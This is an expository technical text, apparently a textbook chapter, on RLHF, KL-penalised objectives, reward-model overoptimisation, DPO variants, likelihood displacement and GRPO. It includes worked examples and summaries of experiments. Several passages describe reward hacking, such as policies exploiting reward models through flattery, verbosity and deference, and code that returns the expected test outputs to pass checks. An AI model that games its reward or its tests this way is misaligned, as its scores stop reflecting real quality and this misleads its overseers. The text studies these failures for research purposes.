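Suppose the reference policy gives half its probability to correct answers, which get a reward of 1, and half to wrong ones, which get 0. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the correct half by exp(2), or 7.39. The weights are then 3.69 and 0.5, so the optimal policy is correct 88 per cent of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.33 nats from the reference. Its objective value is 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.33, or 0.72. A policy that was always correct would get a reward of 1 but have a KL penalty of 0.5 × 0.69, so its objective value would be only 0.65.

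Answers with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies. If algebra made up 40 per cent of all answers before training and drawn constructions 10 per cent, together forming the correct half, the optimal policy would use algebra about 70 per cent of the time and constructions about 18 per cent, still a ratio of four to one. Two common answers with the same reward therefore both remain common. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) repeats a claim from the theoretical literature that this kind of training can only specify targets with a single peak, which is too strong if taken literally.

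In practice, however, a learned reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, and a small β magnifies small differences. The scores of the formal and casual replies differ by 0.41. If the reference writes both equally often, the optimal policy at a β of 0.5 prefers the formal reply by 2.25 to 1. At the β of about 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used, the ratio is over 600 million to 1. That policy would almost always give the formal reply, even if human preferences were split 60:40 and the reward model had learned the split perfectly. A PPO run normally stops well short of this optimum, but it moves towards it.

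The derivation treats each prompt separately and ignores the fact that the model uses the same weights for all of them, so the formula cannot predict what happens on prompts that were not sampled in training.

### When higher scores go with worse answers

The reward model is trained on a limited set of answers, and optimisation moves the policy towards answers unlike them. If longer answers usually won in the comparisons, the score may keep rising with length well after people would stop preferring the longer answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list verbosity, flattery and a deferential tone among the features that policies have exploited in this way. InstructGPT also tended to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that too many factors were involved to predict the result. Ouyang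 and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts.

Measuring how this develops during training would require people to judge new answers at every stage, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

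They used two methods of optimisation. One was PPO with no KL penalty. The other was best-of-n, which leaves the weights alone, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL, they fitted the gold score's gain over the original policy with

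best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d),

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n formula has passed a good test. Gao and colleagues chose it from data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The second curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b × d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gain is 1.0 at a KL of 1 nat and 1.45 at 4 nats. It peaks at 1.79 when the KL is about 20 nats, then declines to 0.79 at 100 nats and zero at about 148 nats. The proxy score rises steadily throughout, so someone who watched only that score would miss the decline.

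Larger proxies had a smaller b, so gold scores peaked higher and at a larger KL. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, and policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the original policy but left the gold score unchanged, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. It makes sense, though, because the penalty contains no information about which high-scoring answers are good.

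Fresh comparisons do supply such information. If a developer collects new ones k times during optimisation, each time on the current policy's answers, the fitted formula implies an additional gain of b × d × ln k. With the illustrative numbers, four rounds would raise the gain at a KL of about 20 nats from 1.79 to about 4.3, and the peak would occur at a larger KL. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the total distance is the sum of the distances covered in each round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

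The gold model is also sometimes a poor substitute for a person. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 selected "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer about potholes damaging vehicles, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and gold models, but not any additional gap between the gold model and human judgement.

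The decline is a different problem from forgetting, because it affects answers to the prompts used in training. The overoptimised policy may still be able to write the better answers it used to give. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model.

### How much divergence the comparisons can support

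Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they prove that

gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

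The proof combines two limits. First, a policy that moves K nats from a starting point chosen without knowledge of the rewards can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of N random draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, so the best of these relevant answers lies roughly σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above it. The two limits are equal when K is about ln(2pM), and further divergence moves the policy towards answers about which the comparisons contain no information.

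The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p is 0.01, 30,000 comparisons support a budget of 6.4 nats and 300,000 support 8.7. Ten times as much data adds 2.3 nats to the budget and raises the upper limit on the gain from 3.6σ to 4.2σ.

This model assumes that the reward of one answer contains no information about the reward of another. A real reward model is useful because it generalises to answers nobody has compared, so the assumption is pessimistic. The number p partly compensates for this, but nobody can look up its value for a real dataset.

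Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They selected answers by best-of-n or by reweighting samples according to the ideal solution. With the smallest proxy, noiseless labels and best-of-n, the square root of ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3 per cent for the square root of M. This is strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, since ln M without the square root explained 99.0 per cent. With noisy labels the fits were slightly worse, at about 95 to 96 per cent.

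These experiments did not train a policy, and they mainly measured the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurred. A developer can't simply stop a PPO run at 6.4 nats, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Some of that divergence is unrelated to the reward.

### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

InstructGPT was trained to produce outputs that people prefer, and contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. But Ouyang and colleagues also found losses on public benchmarks, and called these losses an alignment tax. The table shows scores for the largest models with a few worked examples in the prompt, where higher is better. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, the translation test is from French to English, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible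 continuation of a passage.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO alone lowered scores by 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. The SFT column suggests that some of the translation loss came before reinforcement learning, but it is only a rough guide because the PPO runs started from a separate SFT model, trained with fewer passes through the demonstrations and with some pretraining text mixed in.

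The last column shows the results after Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the PPO objective that raises the probability of ordinary pretraining text. This is replay in the sense used for SFT. Most of the losses disappeared, and contractors liked the answers about as much as before, but training took roughly twice as long. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF also reduces the losses, with less computation.

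The recovery was less complete without worked examples in the prompt. In that format, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, and the model trained with pretraining text scored 15.2. The latter scored 33.3 with examples, so it had kept much of its ability to do the task but lost some of its tendency to answer in the expected way when asked without them. This doesn't explain the losses in the PPO column, which persisted even with examples.

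### What the KL penalty protects

On the prompts used in training, a KL limit restricts how common a rare kind of answer can become. Suppose the reference writes gibberish in one answer out of 1,000. A policy within 2 nats of it on that prompt can write gibberish at most 39 per cent of the time. This restriction is loose, and it disappears at ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, where the policy could write only gibberish. Divergence adds up over tokens, so in an answer of 200 tokens, 6.9 nats is an average of only 0.035 per token. A KL limit does even less to preserve common kinds of answer, since a policy can stop giving one with only a small increase in divergence, as in the earlier geometry example.

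The penalty also depends on which prompts the policy answers during training. InstructGPT's prompts were mostly requests from OpenAI's customers. In a sample of these requests, 2.6 per cent were questions about a supplied passage, which is the task in SQuADv2 and DROP. Over 96 per cent of the training data was in English. A policy could therefore get much worse at reading comprehension or at translating French without incurring much of a penalty.

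Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty would help. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised β in steps to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, and measured distance from the original GPT-3 so that the penalty would also count losses from SFT. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell considerably. Giving enough weight to pretraining text restored both scores and reduced the reward much less, most likely because that text contained material related to the lost skills, while the prompts used to calculate the KL contained very little.

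At the values of β that developers use, the penalty keeps the policy's answers to training prompts reasonably close to the reference model's. This slows overoptimisation and makes the policy unlikely to end up producing high-scoring nonsense, but it does not guarantee that any particular skill is preserved.

### Capability losses in newer models

Later work has found similar declines in capability, of varying size. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering, much as it had in InstructGPT.

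*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons. The model's alignment score rose by 3.8 points, while its average on five general tests fell by 5.4. It lost 9.9 points on IFEval and 8.6 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, but only 2.6 on MMLU. Training on a random selection of the data raised alignment by 3.2 points and lowered the general average by 2.1, keeping most of the gain with well under half the loss. These figures show the effect of learning from a particular set of comparisons and do not isolate the effect of a reward model or a KL penalty.

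The same increase in alignment strength can also weaken one model's reasoning much more than another's. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes an added layer whose alignment strength a developer can adjust. Raising the strength from 0 to 2 lowered the GSM8K score of Llama-3.1-8B from 57.0 to 54.7 and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 82.2 to 65.5. The paper calls the overall decline in reasoning slight, but that description hardly fits Qwen2.5-7B. Both models improved by 5 to 7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

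Developers can also combine alignment training with other reinforcement learning, in which case they should compare the result with a model given only the other training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replaced 5 per cent of an ordinary training mix with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The resulting model beat one trained on the ordinary mix alone, with the same amount of computing, in 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment, safety and health, and was significantly worse in 3. On health questions, the gains were largest for factual accuracy and avoiding errors, so the alignment training also improved the quality of the answers. However, the rewards came from written criteria for each conversation, and the result may not carry over to a reward model trained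 on human comparisons.

### Diversity of answers

A model can keep its benchmark scores and still lose the ability to give varied answers, which matters for brainstorming, fiction and any method that samples many attempts and picks the best. Earlier studies found that RLHF makes answers more alike, as expected from the ideal solution when β is small. But many of these studies compared a finished chat model with a pretrained one, so their results include the effect of SFT.

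Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how each stage of post-training changed diversity in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage. For every prompt, they sampled 16 answers and measured how much these differed in meaning, averaging over 15 tasks. Olmo 3's final stage uses rewards that a program can check, with no reward model and no KL penalty, so the results are only indirect evidence about RLHF. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

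| Model | SFT | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Preference training removed much more diversity from the Instruct model than from the Think model, which had already lost most of its diversity during SFT on reasoning traces from only two teachers. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent of their diversity on average. A KL penalty therefore isn't always necessary to preserve diversity, at least with checkable rewards. A narrow set of demonstrations can also remove most of a model's diversity before any reward model is used.

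Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 per cent of the decline remained on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and 83 per cent remained on IFEval. In creative writing, which has no correct answers, diversity fell by 63 per cent in both the Think and Instruct models, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97 per cent of the time. The trained models are better for a reader who wants one good story, but someone who asks for sixteen will get roughly two or three distinct ones, compared with about seven from the pretrained model.

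## Training directly on preference pairs

RLHF requires a second model to score answers and a training loop in which the policy keeps writing new ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can skip both and train the policy directly on preference comparisons. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the formula for RLHF's ideal policy.

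### From the ideal policy to a loss

With the prompt x written out, that formula solved for the reward is

r(x, y) = β × ln( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β × ln Z(x).

Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so the term β ln Z(x) is the same for both answers and cancels. The remaining part is the implicit reward,

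s(y) = β × ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

which a program can calculate from the policy and the reference model. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, the margin is s(A) − s(B). The predicted chance that people prefer A is 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)), and DPO's loss is the negative logarithm of that prediction:

loss = ln( 1 + exp(−margin) ).

This is the loss that RLHF uses to train a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the learned score.

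Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and the frozen reference model is used to compute a reference probability for each answer. Rafailov and colleagues recommend drawing both answers from the SFT model that serves as the reference. If the answers in a public dataset came from another model, they first run SFT on the preferred answers to get a reference that resembles that model. The policy generates no text during training, which removes the slowest part of RLHF.

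Each gradient step pushes up the log-probability of the preferred response, A, and pushes down that of the rejected response, B, with equal strength: β times the predicted chance that people prefer B. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so that chance is 50 per cent for every pair. Once the policy predicts a 90 per cent chance that people prefer A, the push is a fifth as strong as it was at the start. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

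### A margin without a level

Suppose that training lowers the probability of the preferred answer from 0.40 to 0.20 and that of the rejected one from 0.30 to 0.02. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (ln 0.5 − ln 0.067), or 0.20, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.597. The two rated answers fall from 70 to 22 per cent of the model's output, and the lost 48 percentage points go to answers that nobody rated. The loss would be exactly the same if training had instead raised the probability of the preferred answer to 0.60 and lowered that of the rejected one to 0.06.

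DPO's loss is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in DPO's use of the reference model. But every policy is optimal under that objective for some reward, namely its own implicit reward. The policy that puts 78 per cent of its probability on unrated answers is optimal for a reward that scores those answers highly, and no comparison in the data contradicts that reward. In RLHF, the policy would sample some of these answers, the reward model would score them, and the KL penalty would apply to them, whereas DPO evaluates only A and B.

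The margin alone doesn't show how training changed the probability of the preferred answers. *ACPO* (2026) compares several preference losses on a vision-language model. All the DPO-based methods ended with a margin of about 27, but their implicit rewards for the preferred answers differed. Under plain DPO, that reward rose early in training and then fell to about 2, while the reward for the rejected answers fell to −25. The positive final reward means the preferred answers were still more probable on average than under the reference model, but most of the margin came from making the rejected answers less probable.

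### IPO, KTO and SimPO

DPO's loss falls whenever the margin grows and reaches zero only at an infinite margin. As Yuan (2026) notes in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, identity preference optimisation (IPO) treats this unbounded growth as the main problem. It uses a squared loss instead:

loss = ( (margin − 1/2) / β )².

The loss is lowest at a margin of 1/2 and rises beyond it. With β at 0.1, training therefore pushes the ratio of A's probability to B's towards about 148 times its value under the reference model.

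Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on answers individually labelled good or bad, so a developer can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without matching them into pairs. The loss falls when a good answer's implicit reward rises relative to a baseline, or when a bad answer's falls. The baseline is an estimate of β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model.

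Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) removes the reference model. In the form that Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) give in *Value Drifts*, the loss is

ln( 1 + exp( −( β × a(A) − β × a(B) − γ ) ) ),

where a(y) is the average log-probability per token of answer y under the current policy and γ is a target margin. Averaging stops long answers from scoring badly merely because they contain more tokens. But this loss has no term that refers to the original model, so, like plain SFT, it sets no limit of its own on how far the policy moves.

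None of these changes guarantees that the preferred answer stays probable. In the example with 0.40 and 0.30, the loss also falls under IPO, and under SimPO if the two answers are equally long. Under KTO, the total loss falls because the loss on the rejected answer drops by more than the loss on the preferred answer rises.

### Where the probability goes

Soon after DPO appeared, several teams noticed that preferred answers often became less probable during training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. They describe it as benign if the probability shifts to equally good answers and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

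Earlier explanations for the fall in the preferred answer's probability were long answers or interference between training examples. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. For each prompt, the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

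| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |

In the first row, the probability went to harmless variants such as "yes" in lower case. In the other rows, where the two tokens meant nearly the same thing, some of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning. Replacing DPO with IPO gave similar results, so capping the margin did not solve the problem.

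A model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, and has another vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its vector and the hidden vector. A step of direct preference optimisation (DPO) moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. When the two tokens are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what their vectors have in common.

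Suppose the vectors had only two entries, for negation and emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (−0.2, −1). Adding this to the hidden vector changes the score of "No" by −0.2, that of "Never" by −1.24 and that of "Yes" by +0.2. If their probabilities were 0.65, 0.05 and 0.30, they become 0.58, 0.02 and 0.40. The model now prefers "No" to "Never" more strongly than before but says "Yes" more often. (Real training also changes the token vectors, which works in favour of the preferred token.)

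A second mechanism, which Ren and Sutherland named the squeezing effect, comes from lowering the probability of rejected answers. When a gradient step lowers one token's score, it raises the scores of the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the most probable of them gains most. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) illustrates this with Pythia-410M, a small open model trained on human comparisons. The preferred and rejected answers both became less probable, while probability concentrated on outputs that were already likely.

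For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES, from the hidden vectors of the two answers. They ranked the pairs in a public preference dataset by this score and trained three models on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The preferred answers lost more probability when the pairs were more similar, and became more probable in the least similar subsets. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses, so a developer can't reliably find the risky pairs by comparing the wording.

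### When refusal training reduces refusals

Displacement can defeat the purpose of training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts from models that already refused most of them. They labelled refusals as preferred. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a reward model chose between them. Training on these pairs with DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rate fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

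Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT loss on the preferred answers also prevented it, but raised refusals less. The experiments used small models and a deliberately narrow dataset. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless.

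An SFT term does not necessarily protect a model's performance on other tasks, even if it keeps the preferred answers probable. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about company filings, using a per-token version of DPO with such a term. In most pairs, the preferred answer was an analysis of about 200 words and the rejected one was a shortened copy without its numbers and dates. The preferred answers stayed about as probable as under the reference model, and over 96 per cent of the margin came from making the rejected ones less probable. Over eight runs, accuracy fell by 0.6 points at extracting details from filings, 3.5 points at writing calls to a software tool and 30 points at sorting queries into five categories.

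The sorting task requires a bare label, so its format is furthest from the long preferred answers. Yuan suggests that this difference explains the loss, but three tasks are too few to establish it, and Yuan did not run a control without the SFT term. Invalid labels became common and then rarer again while wrong labels kept increasing, so format errors explain only part of the loss. On the extraction task, scoring caused most of an apparent collapse. Partway through training, a scorer that required an exact match gave 62 per cent, and one that accepted "1" for "Item 1" gave 99.

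Other remedies change the divergence from which the loss is derived. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for alternatives to KL that keep the algebra tractable without driving the probabilities of both answers towards zero. However, Yuan cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 variants beat ordinary DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons.

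### Overoptimisation without a reward model

The overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured also occurs without a separate reward model, because DPO's implicit reward is still an estimate from a limited set of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports it consistently across KL budgets for DPO, IPO and SLiC, another loss on preference pairs, in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The experiments did not include larger models.

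IPO sets a finite target for the margin, but this is not enough to prevent overoptimisation. A model can also fit the preference data better but reason worse. Yuan reports that Pollanen (2026) varied β in a Llama model and found a correlation of −0.91 between the margin and performance on logic tasks. The correlation is across separate runs, so it does not show that performance declines steadily as the margin grows within a single run.

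### Scores after each stage

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO weakened mathematics and reasoning. It connects this with displacement, since few answers to a mathematics problem are correct and probability that leaves a correct answer can easily move to a wrong one. The results in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) look quite different. The paper gives scores after each stage of post-training, and the table shows them for two versions of the model with 32 billion parameters. LiveCodeBench tests programming, PopQA tests knowledge of often obscure facts, and AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to compare answers with those of another model.

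| Test | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 93.8 |
| MMLU | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| PopQA | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
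| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 |

DPO raised most scores, including those for mathematics and programming. The clearest losses were 3.2 points on safety for Instruct and 3.3 on IFEval for Think, although the IFEval loss is 1.4 in another table in the same paper. The PopQA gains of 4 to 5 points probably do not come from new knowledge, since reinforcement learning removed most or all of them. DPO may instead have made the models more willing to attempt an answer.

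In the Think model's preference data, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Further SFT on Qwen3-32B's reasoning made Olmo worse, but DPO on the pairs made it better, so answers that are no longer useful as demonstrations can still be useful in comparisons. In a 7-billion-parameter version, DPO also increased the share of AIME problems solved within 32 attempts, so the higher accuracy on single attempts did not reduce the range of problems the model could solve.

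These figures come from successive training stages, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. DPO added 15 points on AIME to Instruct and 4.5 to Think, but Think was already 58 points ahead after SFT and had much less room to improve. The stages also used different data. Ettinger and colleagues used their evaluation suite to help choose learning rates and dataset sizes, so they were unlikely to keep a DPO run that seriously damaged the model. Some effects of a stage may also appear only in the next one. When they ran reinforcement learning from both the SFT and the DPO checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model, starting from DPO worked better overall.

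The order of training stages affects smaller measurements too. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how often successive versions of OLMo-2-7B failed to recall information from the prompt. Failures fell from 194 in 400 before post-training to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. SFT may have taught the skill best, or it may have fixed the easiest failures because it came first. According to the paper, such comparisons do not isolate the effect of an objective.

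### The same starting point with different pairs

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, avoid much of this problem by starting from the same SFT checkpoint each time. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B and a Qwen-2.5-7B model with DPO on five public datasets, using identical settings. Scores on both mathematics tests rose at least slightly in all ten runs, so DPO doesn't inherently damage a model's mathematical ability.

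Other results depended on the choice of preference pairs. Training Llama on the broad dataset TuluDPO raised its score by 9.3 points on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and by 3.0 points on ARC, a set of school science questions. Training it on Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only programming, raised its HumanEval score by 12.8 points but lowered its ARC score by 9.9. The drop in ARC also depended on the model, since the same programming pairs raised Qwen's HumanEval score by 11.9 points and left its ARC score almost unchanged.

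Identical settings do not make the comparison entirely fair, because the datasets differ in size and a learning rate that suits one may be too high for another, as the SFT experiments showed. The labels are also noisy. In four of the datasets, a separate reward model agreed with the recorded preference in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs, which may reflect mistakes in either the labels or the reward model.

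### Which stage sets a model's expressed values

Many of the values a model expresses may already be in place before preference training, which is meant to align the model with human values. Bhatia and colleagues asked Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many points during post-training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing, and its labels matched those of human checkers in 92 of 100 cases.

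The choice of SFT data quickly and strongly affected the models' political stances. On immigration, training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training on the synthetic Alpaca dataset barely changed the share of neutral answers but raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points. The models had learned the most common stance in each dataset, although neither dataset was meant to teach political positions. Of the relevant examples, 72 per cent in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent in Alpaca were supportive.

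Bhatia and colleagues then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO with two common preference datasets. They report little or no further change, which understates some of their results. On climate change, SimPO raised support by 27 points and PPO by 20, both more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. Still, the changes were mostly smaller than those from WildChat, because the comparisons contained little information about values. The two answers in a typical pair differed in style or length and rarely took opposite positions.

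To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues generated new pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supporting answer was preferred, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO did not raise it. They attribute PPO's result to its KL penalty, and a smaller β did allow more change. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model towards opposition, but opposition did not become its dominant stance.

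A simpler explanation for this asymmetry is that a margin multiplies the odds between two answers. If a model supports a policy in 50 per cent of its answers and opposes it in 5 per cent, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of support. A tenfold change towards support makes them 100 to 1, while a tenfold change towards opposition only makes them even. The paper instead attributes the asymmetry to DPO's gradient being strongest for answers already probable under the reference. The loss does not support that explanation, because its weighting is the same for every pair at the start of training.

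## Optimising rewards that a program can check

A policy trained against a reward model can learn to exploit that model's errors. For some tasks, a program can score the answer instead of a reward model. It can compare a final number with the known solution, run code against a test suite, or count the words in a reply that has to stay under 100. This score, called a verifiable reward, is usually 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails.

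### From checked answers to an update

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a common algorithm for training on verifiable rewards. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, a program checks them, and the training program converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The gradient step pushes each answer's log-probability up or down in proportion to its advantage. The group mean replaces PPO's value function, so developers have one fewer network to train. They can still add PPO's clipping and a KL penalty.

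A correct answer has a larger effect when it is rare. If only one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87, while each wrong answer gets −0.26. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training also makes a pointless detour in a correct proof more probable.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, all the advantages are zero and the group produces no update. If the policy solves a problem in 10 per cent of its attempts, a group of 5 contains no correct answer 59 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for a group of 64. Problems that the policy nearly always solves also produce few updates, so most of the learning comes from problems of intermediate difficulty.

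### Answers that pass an incomplete check

Any answer that passes gets the full reward, whether or not it is good. A mathematics checker typically compares only final answers, so it rewards a flawed derivation that happens to end in the right number. Suppose a policy solves a programming task properly in 30 per cent of attempts, and in another 10 per cent writes code that just returns the outputs expected by the known tests. If training raises the pass rate to 100 per cent and keeps the two kinds of answer in the same proportion, 75 per cent of answers will be proper solutions and 25 per cent will be fakes. The policy has become better at programming but also cheats more often, and, as with reward overoptimisation, the score alone does not reveal the problem.

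### Retention at equal performance

Several groups reported in 2025 that training on verifiable rewards causes less forgetting than SFT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this by comparing the two methods across the whole trade-off frontier between learning a new task and forgetting old ones. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and calls to software tools, using the same prompts for both methods. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with groups of 64 answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and no KL penalty.

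The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings, kept those within 2 points of the frontier between new-task accuracy and old benchmark scores, and fitted a curve to them. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss of old skill. In chemistry and tool use, SFT kept some old skill at modest levels of new-task accuracy and lost it quickly as accuracy rose further. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed a similar pattern, with opening and closing drawers as the old skill. SFT on the chemistry task showed the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

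Unlike many earlier comparisons, this one accounts for how much each method taught. However, the SFT demonstrations came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, both far larger models with their own ways of writing, so the result concerns SFT on text from other models. The lowest SFT learning rate was 0.00001, and Joshi and colleagues got one of their best results at half that.

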